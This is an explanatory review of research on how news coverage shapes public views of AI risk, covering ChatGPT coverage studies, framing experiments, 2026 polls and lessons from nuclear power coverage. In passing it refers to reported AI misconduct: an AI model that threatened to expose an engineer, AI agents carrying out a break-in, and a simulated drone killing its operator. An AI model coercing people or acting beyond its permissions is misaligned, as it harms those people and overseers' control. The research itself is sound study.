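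The researchers collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that 17 outlets published between January and October 2023, counting a newspaper's print and online editions as separate outlets. Software translated each sentence about ChatGPT into English and labelled it positive, neutral or negative. An article's tone was the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones, so it could range from −1 to +1. Over the same months, the researchers repeatedly surveyed a panel of Dutch adults. Their analysis began with 1,212 people, and 750 remained in the last round.

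To connect the two, Dubèl and colleagues estimated how much coverage, and of what tone, each person had probably seen in the four weeks before each survey:

*exposure = the sum, over all outlets, of (days per week the person uses the outlet × number of ChatGPT articles it published × their average tone)*

Suppose a newspaper published 20 articles with an average tone of −0.2, and a news site published 10 with an average tone of +0.1. Anna reads the newspaper five days a week and the site two days, so her score is 5 × 20 × (−0.2) plus 2 × 10 × 0.1, or −18. Bram reads the newspaper one day a week and the site every day. His score is 1 × 20 × (−0.2) plus 7 × 10 × 0.1, or +3. If the tone of coverage shapes opinion, Anna should become gloomier about ChatGPT than Bram. Leaving out the tone gives the sheer amount of coverage, which is 120 for Anna and 90 for Bram. (The researchers used the logarithm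 of that amount, because the raw scores were very uneven.)

People exposed to more coverage were more likely to learn of ChatGPT. The share of the panel that had heard of it rose from 56 per cent in January and February 2023 to 88 per cent in September and October. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the statistical model predicted that 54 per cent of those whose exposure was one standard deviation above average would learn of it by the next survey, against 45 per cent of those one standard deviation below. The model held age, education and other characteristics constant.

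The tone of coverage had no detectable effect on opinion. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the average stayed between 3.3 and 3.6, slightly below neutral. Neither the coverage nor the public became more negative, so there was no sign of a panic. People with more exposure to negative coverage didn't become noticeably more pessimistic than others. The margin of error was fairly small, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that coverage one standard deviation more negative lowered opinions by at most about a tenth of a point between one survey and the next.

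Samuel and colleagues compared fearful headlines to a pinch of cyanide in a bowl of rice, suggesting that even a small amount of frightening news has a strong effect. If so, readers of gloomier outlets should have shown some effect, but they did not.

But the study could have missed some effects. It inferred exposure from people's usual reading habits, and a subscriber may skip every article about ChatGPT. Such errors tend to hide real effects, although the exposure estimates were accurate enough to predict awareness. The study also measured negative tone, which is only a rough guide to alarm, and it would not have counted an article about extinction that didn't name ChatGPT.

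The method's most important limitation is that it compares readers of different outlets. If every outlet runs the same frightening story, or everyone hears it from friends and on social media, readers' opinions will shift together and the comparison will find no effect. The method is therefore badly suited to measuring a media storm like that of September 2026, which reached almost everyone.

*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, a survey of 1,000 American adults about the 2024 presidential election, seems to point the other way. Four in five were worried about AI's role in election misinformation. Worry was associated with following the news, particularly on television, but not with having used AI tools. A single survey can't show whether television made people worry or worried people watched more television. Dubèl and colleagues partly avoided this problem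 by questioning the same people repeatedly and accounting for their earlier opinions.

First-hand experience may counteract some of what people read. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Using it didn't make them feel more at risk from it, and it made their attitudes towards the technology more positive. Dutch opinion may have stayed steady partly because people were trying ChatGPT while they read about it, though neither study tested this.

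### From one sentence to an hour

Alarming coverage seems to have a larger effect when people read more of it, at least up to the length of an article. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a single sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55 per cent among people who read it, 58 per cent among those who read no such sentence and 59 per cent among those who read a hopeful one. The experiment also used pictures of menacing film robots.

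Full articles change beliefs more. In May 2024, another American experiment used mock news stories of about 400 words. A negative story described AI's errors, its use for surveillance and the damage it might do to education. It lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, schooling and quality of life by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. A positive story raised them half as much, by 0.4 points. The negative story also increased support for government regulation by about 0.2 points. However, it was mostly about immediate harms, and it combined so many that nobody can tell which ones persuaded people.

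Plain information can also shift beliefs in a calmer direction. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test of several short definitions of AI. The two best led people to think more about software that finds patterns in data and less about a conscious machine.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 test that used material closer to real clickbait. The organisation, which campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, showed 500 American and Dutch participants articles from outlets including Vox and Salon, a CNN clip of Stephen Hawking, or a YouTube video titled "I Tried To Warn You" and billed as Elon Musk's "LAST WARNING". Before and after, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5 per cent to 20.3 per cent, and videos had a larger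 effect than articles.

The test had no control group, so some of the increase may have come from asking the same question twice with an obvious hint in between. The items also differed in length, format and speaker as well as in style, so the test can't show whether the capital letters contributed to the increase. The organisation calls the increase a gain in awareness, which assumes that the higher estimate is closer to the truth.

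Sensational style may weaken a message. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) reports an experiment on news about other subjects, in which clickbait headlines made people trust an article less, whatever position it took. Quotations from experts made them trust it more, whether or not the article was accurate. If readers treat AI news the same way, a lurid headline about a robot uprising will attract clicks but make readers suspicious of the article, and a sober article quoting a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent will be more persuasive.

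The most sustained attempt at persuasion was an event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke and then took questions from the physics lecturer Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 per cent to 70 per cent.

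That jump exaggerates how much people's estimates changed. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent or 60 to 80 per cent, and the median is the range picked by the 45th of the 89 people when ordered by their answers. If 44 people choose 60 per cent or higher, the median falls in the range below, and one more person switching to the higher range moves it up by 20 points. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, about the same increase as in the Existential Risk Observatory's test. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

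The audience was also unusual, having chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. They knew what the speaker wanted them to conclude, and the speaker helped to write the study. The study had no comparison group, and the second survey came immediately after the talk.

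The change in people's estimates varied with how familiar they already were with the subject. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin had put counterarguments to Soares, and the study suggests that these may have meant more to experts, but two people are too few to support any explanation. A first encounter with the argument does seem to change people's minds more than later ones.

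### What moves people to act

A person can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each question showed four messages, and people picked the ones they found most and least compelling. After 15 questions, a typical person had seen each message three or four times.

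Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate the speed of exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All are plausible, but the test didn't examine any of them.

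These researchers are campaigners who believe the existential danger is real, so they had no obvious wish to find that warnings about it don't work. But they go beyond their evidence when they call such messages ineffective. Even people who found all four messages alarming had to name one as the least compelling, so a message that came last was weaker than the others but could still work by itself. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone signed a petition. Three messages per theme is very few, so a single message can change a theme's score. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the mental health theme, and a better-written warning about extinction might have raised the score for its theme.

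The result still counts against the distraction hypothesis. These Americans had to choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings didn't require. After almost three years of prominent extinction warnings, they preferred messages about jobs and children to messages about extinction.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which the political scientists Menon and Zhang told people that AI might transform work, and varied how soon they said it could happen. Hearing that it could happen soon did little to worry people, and the researchers describe the public as cautious but not panicked. People may find a campaign message about jobs compelling because they already care about the subject, without becoming more afraid when they read it.

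Fear of losing work can also discourage the political action that campaigners hope for. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) summarises research by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, who found that seeing AI as a replacement for workers made people view democracy as less legitimate and participate less in politics. This side effect came from a familiar, immediate harm, whereas critics usually worry about the side effects of covering extinction.

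### Why the results differ

There is little evidence on whether alarming coverage changes what people believe. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that only 12.4 per cent, or about 31, used survey experiments. Hardly any of the 251 dealt with artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks), the kind described in most warnings of extinction.

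The evidence is limited, but two studies that seem to conflict could both be right because they made different comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had just read five alarming headlines with people who had read none. Dubèl and colleagues compared people whose news differed only somewhat, up to four weeks after they might have seen it. Suppose that five headlines raise a belief by 0.25 points and that half of the remaining effect fades every week, a rate invented for this example because Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure it. After four weeks the increase would be less than 0.02 points, far too small for a survey of a thousand people to detect.

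Repetition would change the sums. With the same invented rate, a reader who saw five such headlines every week would end up about half a point higher after each new batch, twice the effect of a single one. Readers might instead grow tired of the warnings, as Upworthy's audience did of its headlines, or see enough reassuring stories to cancel them out. An experiment would have to continue for months to distinguish these possibilities. (Research on nuclear power has looked at decades of repeated coverage.)

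The Harvard event lasted much longer than a glance at headlines, and it let people raise objections and hear answers. It also attracted an audience that was willing to be persuaded, whereas most people who see a headline have not sought it out.

Future experiments could underestimate the effect of alarming coverage. At Harvard, people new to the subject changed their minds most, and in early 2024 many of Hoes and Gilardi's participants had probably read little about AI and extinction. Since the media storm of September 2026, far fewer people can be new to the idea. If researchers repeated the experiment now, the control group would read no headlines during the test but would already have heard the warning many times. Its beliefs might then match those of the people shown headlines, even if coverage had changed everyone's beliefs before the experiment.

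## Does the public misjudge AI risk?

Most polls measure only how much people fear AI, which doesn't show how well they understand it. To show that people have misjudged a risk, a pollster would have to ask about something with a known answer, and few do. The polls show that Americans are worried about AI, that about half of them were worried years before the media storm of September 2026, and that few understand how it works. There is much less evidence that they worry because they don't understand it.

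### How the question changes the answer

Two polls from the autumn of 2026 attracted particular attention. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

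Such figures depend heavily on the answers people can choose from. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in every one, but the gap varied. Many people choose a middle answer if there is one. In the Pew Research Center's June survey, 37 per cent said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

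The polling firm Ipsos asked Americans about AI's effect on society in two ways within about a month. In its September poll for Reuters, 39 per cent called the effect negative, 11 per cent called it positive, and the other half gave neither answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In its October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, leaving almost nobody in between, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The nearly fourfold difference in positive answers does not show that Americans had warmed to AI.

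Questions about extinction vary even more. YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers that wording ambiguous because one person may answer according to how likely extinction seems and another according to how terrible it would be. Other pollsters ask how great the risk is. Public First offered several levels of risk in a September survey for Politico, which Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) summarises. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of registered voters about how likely extinction was.

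| Poll | Date | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | November 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
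| The Argument (Jain) | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% of voters |
| Public First | September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could truthfully tell a pollster that they are "somewhat concerned" about it and that it is unlikely. A headline writer can therefore cite either three in four Americans or one in four, without misquoting any poll, by choosing between questions about concern and likelihood.

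Some headlines about these polls were clickbait. Blaze Media's said that most people "think AI could do this to humanity", without saying what "this" was. Jain's headline was overstated. Only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That doesn't mean they "don't care", because a voter struggling to pay the rent may still care about AI. Others may feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* to the Associated Press and said he couldn't do anything to control where AI was heading. He worried most about losing his job.

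### Before and after September 2026

The Reuters/Ipsos poll is one of the few conducted both shortly before and shortly after the storm began. The share of Americans who called AI's effect on society negative rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in the four days ending on 20 September, the highest since the series started in March. But chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference if the August poll was about the same size as the September one, which had 1,277 participants.

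Quinnipiac's figure for expected harm didn't rise. In March, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). In late September, 53 per cent did. Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for its question about human survival, so we can't tell from the 73 per cent whether that fear had grown.

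The 64 per cent who said in October that AI was developing too fast weren't a sign of new alarm either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent had already said so in February, and YouGov (2026) puts the figure at 71 per cent in May. The polls are hard to compare, partly because Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75 per cent and make October look like a fall. Pew's Eileen Yam told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people say they're not sure on some questions about AI.

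The largest change in public concern about AI came after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 per cent through June 2026. Among young adults, however, concern kept rising. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited by June, the first majority in that group. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, especially young ones, became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes.

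Fear of extinction may have changed more than the general mood. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by September 2026. Some of the increase among liberals probably came before the storm, since YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction was rising among Americans as a whole.

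Even a sudden jump in worry in September wouldn't have shown that coverage misled anyone. The break-in by OpenAI's agents and Coxon's resignation were real events, and nearly everyone learned about them from the news, directly or through friends. A pollster would get the same answer from someone who became more worried after reading an accurate account of the break-in as from someone misled by an invented detail.

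In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Comparing them with everyone else wouldn't show whether coverage makes people worry, since people who are already worried may follow such news more closely. To test that, researchers would have to vary the coverage of a single event, for example by randomly assigning readers either an accurate or an exaggerated report of the same break-in.

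The gap between liberals and conservatives suggests that events alone don't determine opinion, because both groups live with the same technology. Senator Sanders treated the warnings as urgent and President Trump called them a hoax, so people may have followed the politicians they trust. Liberals and conservatives also read different outlets, and these polls can't separate the two influences.

### Do frightened people know less?

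The best recent evidence on what people know about AI comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and rewarded correct answers to factual questions. They asked, for example, how large language models such as ChatGPT work. People could choose prediction techniques (the correct answer), a predefined set of rules, or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain.

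Only 24 per cent chose correctly. Random guessing among three answers would produce about 33 per cent, so many people must have had a wrong idea of how the models work rather than no idea. Either wrong answer could affect how they judge a risk. Someone who thinks a chatbot follows fixed rules may assume that engineers can find and correct the faulty rule, while someone who thinks it copies a brain may expect it to have human motives, such as resentment.

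Battiston and colleagues also asked people how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers. About 12 per cent came within five of the right number, and most guessed too high. That is an error, but few people need to know the figure, and factory robots have little to do with the warnings of September 2026.

Americans don't seem to feel they are learning much about AI. In March 2026, 45 per cent said they knew a great deal or a good amount about it, compared with 47 per cent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

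If ignorance caused the fear, people who know more about AI should be calmer. Several polls suggest the opposite:

- In late 2024, 36 per cent of American adults were concerned about AI ending the human race, but the figure was 49 per cent among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports.
- An older poll by YouGov found this concern among 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often and 37 per cent of those who never did.
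- People who have worked in the technology industry were about as likely as everyone else to fear that some technology would end humanity (43 and 41 per cent), according to a March 2026 survey by YouGov.

These figures call for some caution. People who say they know a great deal may not, and frequent users differ from other people in age and education. Some may worry more about everything. YouGov found that people who never used AI were also less concerned about some other possible causes of extinction, though both groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons. Using AI may not cause the worry either, since it made people more positive in the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues.

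The same pattern appears between countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. News coverage may contribute to this, but so may differences in wages, trust in government and what people hope to gain.

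### How specialists' expectations compare

The public and the people who build AI disagree most about AI's future. In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared the views of its staff with those of American adults. The two groups had largely agreed in August about what AI could already do. But 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public.

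A more detailed survey suggests that many Americans expect AI to improve very little. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people how AI compared with professionals at various tasks and how it would compare in ten years.

| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
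| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |

Each person rated only 15 of the 22 tasks, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. For software and science, the two fields where AI's progress has drawn the most attention, people's forecasts for 2036 were nearly the same as their opinion of AI in 2026. Some answers still allowed for improvement, since AI could get better and remain worse than a professional. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that hype has convinced most people that machines will soon do everything.

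Anthropic's staff know far more about AI than most people do, but they also chose to join a company that expects rapid progress, and many presumably own shares in it. Outside specialists can be more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform top professionals (those at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, answered 2047. A Nobel-level discovery is a much lower bar than mastering every such occupation, so these specialists and Anthropic's staff could all be right. The institute also collected its answers in April and May, before the summer's events.

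On extinction, the public may be closer to specialists than it appears. AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent in 2023, while participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's test gave a mean of 13.5 per cent before they read anything. A few very high answers can raise a mean much more than a median. If nine people say 5 per cent and one says 90, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 13.5. The researchers' question also covered a similarly permanent loss of control, as well as extinction.

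People who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are much further from the typical researcher's view. They made up 17 per cent of Americans in the Public First survey. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the results, gives an average of 12 per cent across the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Human extinction would affect all six countries equally, so the higher American figure can't reflect a greater danger there. Some people may have chosen the strongest answer to express alarm rather than to estimate a probability.

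### Mistakes and open disputes

The people who thought language models follow a predefined set of rules were wrong, as were those who overestimated the number of robots. Some respondents told YouGov they expected AI to be no better at software or science in ten years. Nobody can yet prove that forecast wrong, but AI has already improved at both since the survey.

Predictions about jobs are harder to judge. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. They may be right, but economists disagree about how many new jobs AI will create. In YouGov's spring survey, 64 per cent expected fewer jobs in the country, but only 36 per cent of employed people were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. These answers are consistent, because if a tenth of all jobs disappeared, nine workers in ten would still have theirs.

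The view that AI is developing too fast depends partly on how much risk someone will accept in return for better medicine or a lead over China, so researchers can't check it as they would a factual claim. Two people with the same information could disagree, although a false belief about AI could still lead someone to the wrong conclusion by their own standards.

The chance that AI will cause human extinction is a factual matter, but specialists' estimates vary so widely that a member of the public who says 1 per cent or 20 per cent is taking a side in an open dispute. Near-certainty of extinction is harder to defend, because most specialists put the chance far lower, although a few, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, come close to that view. Anyone who is nearly certain that there is no danger has to explain why so many researchers who work on these systems disagree.

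People's priorities look more sensible than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. In the October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65 per cent a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, compared with 33 per cent for extinction. Hacking by AI had already happened. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent more about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order of concern in a mid-September poll, days after Coxon's warning.

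No published poll appears to have included questions about the beliefs that would best reveal distortion. A pollster could ask whether the engineer whom Claude threatened to expose was a real person, or whether an American military drone killed its operator in a simulation. Both questions have known answers, so comparing the replies of people who saw only the headlines with those of people who read the articles would show where the errors came from.

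## What did coverage of nuclear power do to public opinion?

The AI polls go back only a few years, and most of the experiments on AI headlines took less than an hour. Research on nuclear power covers three famous accidents and decades of news stories and surveys. Many people think they know what it shows. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported the view that "scare coverage" had almost paralysed the American nuclear industry after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It quoted the British journalist Henry Fairlie, who wrote that there had been a scare but no disaster. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* treats the accident as a guide to how Americans might react if AI visibly caused serious but limited damage.

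Coverage probably deepened and prolonged the public's fear of nuclear power. But the reporting of the accident was more reassuring than people remember, and American utilities had lost interest in reactors years earlier.

### From "atoms for peace" to "nuclear nightmare"

Gamson and Modigliani (1989), in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, studied how television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns covered the subject from 1945 onwards. They focused on events that prompted commentators to explain what nuclear power meant, such as President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953 and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

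They sorted the material into "packages", each made up of a central idea, called a frame, and the metaphors, catchphrases and images that bring it to mind. For example, a cartoonist who draws a genie leaving a bottle doesn't need to add that people have released something they can't control.

| Package | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power brings growth and a better life |
| Energy independence | It frees the country from foreign oil |
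| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, but a terrible price will come due |
| Runaway | People have started something they can no longer control |
| Public accountability | Companies and officials hide the dangers and answer to nobody |
| Not cost-effective | It is a bad investment |
| Soft paths | Smaller, gentler energy sources suit a better society |

People can share a package and still disagree about whether to support nuclear power. Someone who sees it as a devil's bargain might still vote for a new plant because they think the electricity is needed. Software that labelled each story positive or negative would miss this distinction.

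In the 1950s and 1960s the progress package had little competition. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes the "peaceful atom" of those years as almost a sedative for fears of the bomb. Reporters seldom questioned it. The 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor near Detroit, in which fuel partly melted, received little attention and became notorious only after a book about it appeared in 1975.

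By then the oil crisis had led supporters to argue that nuclear power would provide energy independence, and a protest movement had raised several arguments against it. The dissertation *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* traces opponents' rhetoric over 34 years and finds that some of it never reached the news. Journalists therefore chose among frames that mostly came from other people.

Three Mile Island changed how journalists framed nuclear power. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, by the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, runaway technology and public accountability became the main frames. *Time* put an ominous picture of the plant on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for construction flaws and incompetent managers at other plants. Chernobyl strengthened these frames in 1986. Nisbet notes that few reports mentioned the American industry's much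 better safety record.

Gamson and Modigliani treat media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems, in which people combine what they read with their own experience and what their friends tell them. They don't claim that the coverage simply caused opinion to change. The packages show which ideas were available to a frightened reader in 1979, but not how many readers adopted them.

### What the reporters actually wrote

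The accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, 12 weeks after the reactor went on line, according to Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Fairlie was right that the plant had switched itself off, but the fuel was still hot enough to melt. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and official studies estimated that the average dose for the two million people in the area was well below that of a chest X-ray.

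President Carter appointed a commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. One of its task forces analysed the first week of coverage by television networks, wire services and major newspapers. According to Power Magazine, the commission had expected sensationalism and didn't find it. Among passages that were clearly either alarming or reassuring, 60 per cent were reassuring. The share was 73 per cent on technical questions alone, which excluded local people's fears and complaints about the lack of information. Of the subjects directly related to the accident, only the possibility of a meltdown received coverage that leaned towards alarm.

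Few people remember the coverage as more reassuring than alarming, and Power Magazine suggests one reason is that frightened people notice bad news. At the overall rate, someone who came across 50 passages of either kind would have seen 30 reassuring ones and 20 alarming ones. A parent deciding whether to leave town had good reason to pay more attention to the alarming ones.

The count also gave a passage the same weight whether it appeared in a headline or the ninth paragraph. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* partly made up for this by separately examining 42 newspapers from around the country. The vast majority covered the accident much as the wire services and the *New York Times* did. A few gave a more frightening and misleading impression through their headlines, graphics and choice of material.

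Many of the mistakes came from reporters' sources. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, was slow to confirm bad news and lost its credibility within three days. Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, decided to say nothing even when its officials believed others were misinforming the public. Neither Metropolitan Edison nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had a plan for informing people about an accident.

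The worst scare concerned a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor. Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media* says the Associated Press reported that the bubble might soon explode, after a warning from an employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hydrogen can't explode without oxygen, and some of the regulator's experts thought radiation was releasing enough oxygen by splitting water. They had overlooked that the surplus hydrogen would recombine with the oxygen under those conditions. The story was false, but the reporter had quoted the regulator correctly. The sociologist Allan Mazur, whom *TMI in Media* cites, judged the reporting generally accurate and traced most factual errors to government and business sources.

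Reporters still made errors of their own. Many had no scientific background, and the Kemeny Commission found that they had particular trouble with radiation and with the odds of a meltdown. David Rubin, who headed the task force, called the radiation coverage "abysmally inadequate", according to the Los Angeles Times. A figure such as "10 millirem an hour" is of little use unless the reader knows where it was measured and how long people were exposed. At that rate, a person receives 1 millirem in six minutes and 240 in a day.

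The Kemeny Commission's harshest finding about local journalists concerns the months before the Three Mile Island accident. Metropolitan Edison had described problems at the new reactor in its weekly press releases, while insisting that the plant was safe. Local outlets did not pursue these reports and often didn't understand them, so any distortion in coverage of Three Mile Island included undue reassurance. In its overview, the commission wrote that it had found no systematic cover-up, but it concluded that both the sources and the press had served the public badly.

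### Does more coverage produce more opposition?

People turned against nuclear power even though most of the statements were reassuring. Mazur's explanation was that opposition to a risky technology "rises and falls with the volume of reporting", whatever the tone of the reports.

Suppose a long article quotes one scientist who says a reactor is safe and another who says it isn't. A reader who can't judge between them learns mainly that experts disagree about something that could be deadly. Many readers will then prefer to do without the reactor. More articles spread this worry to more people, even if every article is balanced, and the worry fades when the articles stop.

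Mazur supported the theory by comparing counts of news stories with polls and other signs of opposition over time. He found that coverage and opposition rose and fell together in the disputes over nuclear power and over adding fluoride to drinking water. After Three Mile Island, opposition jumped while coverage was heaviest, then eased over the following months as coverage declined.

The Three Mile Island accident itself could have caused both the coverage and the opposition. The 1966 Fermi accident offers a useful comparison because it also melted fuel without causing known deaths, but received little coverage. It produced little public opposition, which fits Mazur's theory. But the two accidents happened 13 years apart, and Three Mile Island was much larger. By 1979, Americans had also lived through Vietnam and Watergate and were less inclined to believe officials.

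The polls also don't fully fit the theory. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares polls by Harris and Cambridge Reports. Both series showed moderate gains in opposition after the accident, but opinion had begun to shift against nuclear power before it. The heavy coverage didn't reach everybody, either. A week after the accident, 21 per cent of people in a poll of the Rocky Mountain states described themselves as "basically uninformed" about it.

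Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* reports that support for building more plants took three years to drop. Bisconti, a polling firm that has long worked for the nuclear industry, attributes the delay to the 1979 energy crisis, when Americans thought they needed the electricity. By 1982 the public was no longer focused on energy and no longer saw a need for new plants. If the volume of coverage alone drove opposition, this decline in attention should have helped the industry.

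This seems to contradict the Harris polls, but the two findings may concern different questions. A person can become more nervous about reactors in a single week and still want more of them during a fuel shortage. The volume theory probably works best for short bursts of coverage of something people already find worrying. It works badly as a general law, because the enthusiastic coverage of the 1950s did not provoke comparable opposition.

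### Dread, unfamiliarity and a shrinking death toll

Public fear of nuclear power had puzzled experts before the accident at Three Mile Island. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power first, ahead of smoking and cars, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. The researchers published these rankings in April 1979, so they had collected them before the accident, and coverage of it can't explain the results.

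The two sides were not simply disagreeing about how many people would die. Laypeople gave nuclear power a very low death toll for an ordinary year. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic explained their answers by two broad dimensions, which emerged when people rated many hazards on a long list of qualities:

- Dread risk combines a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits.
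- Unknown risk covers dangers that people can't observe, that are new or poorly understood, or that do their harm only after a delay.

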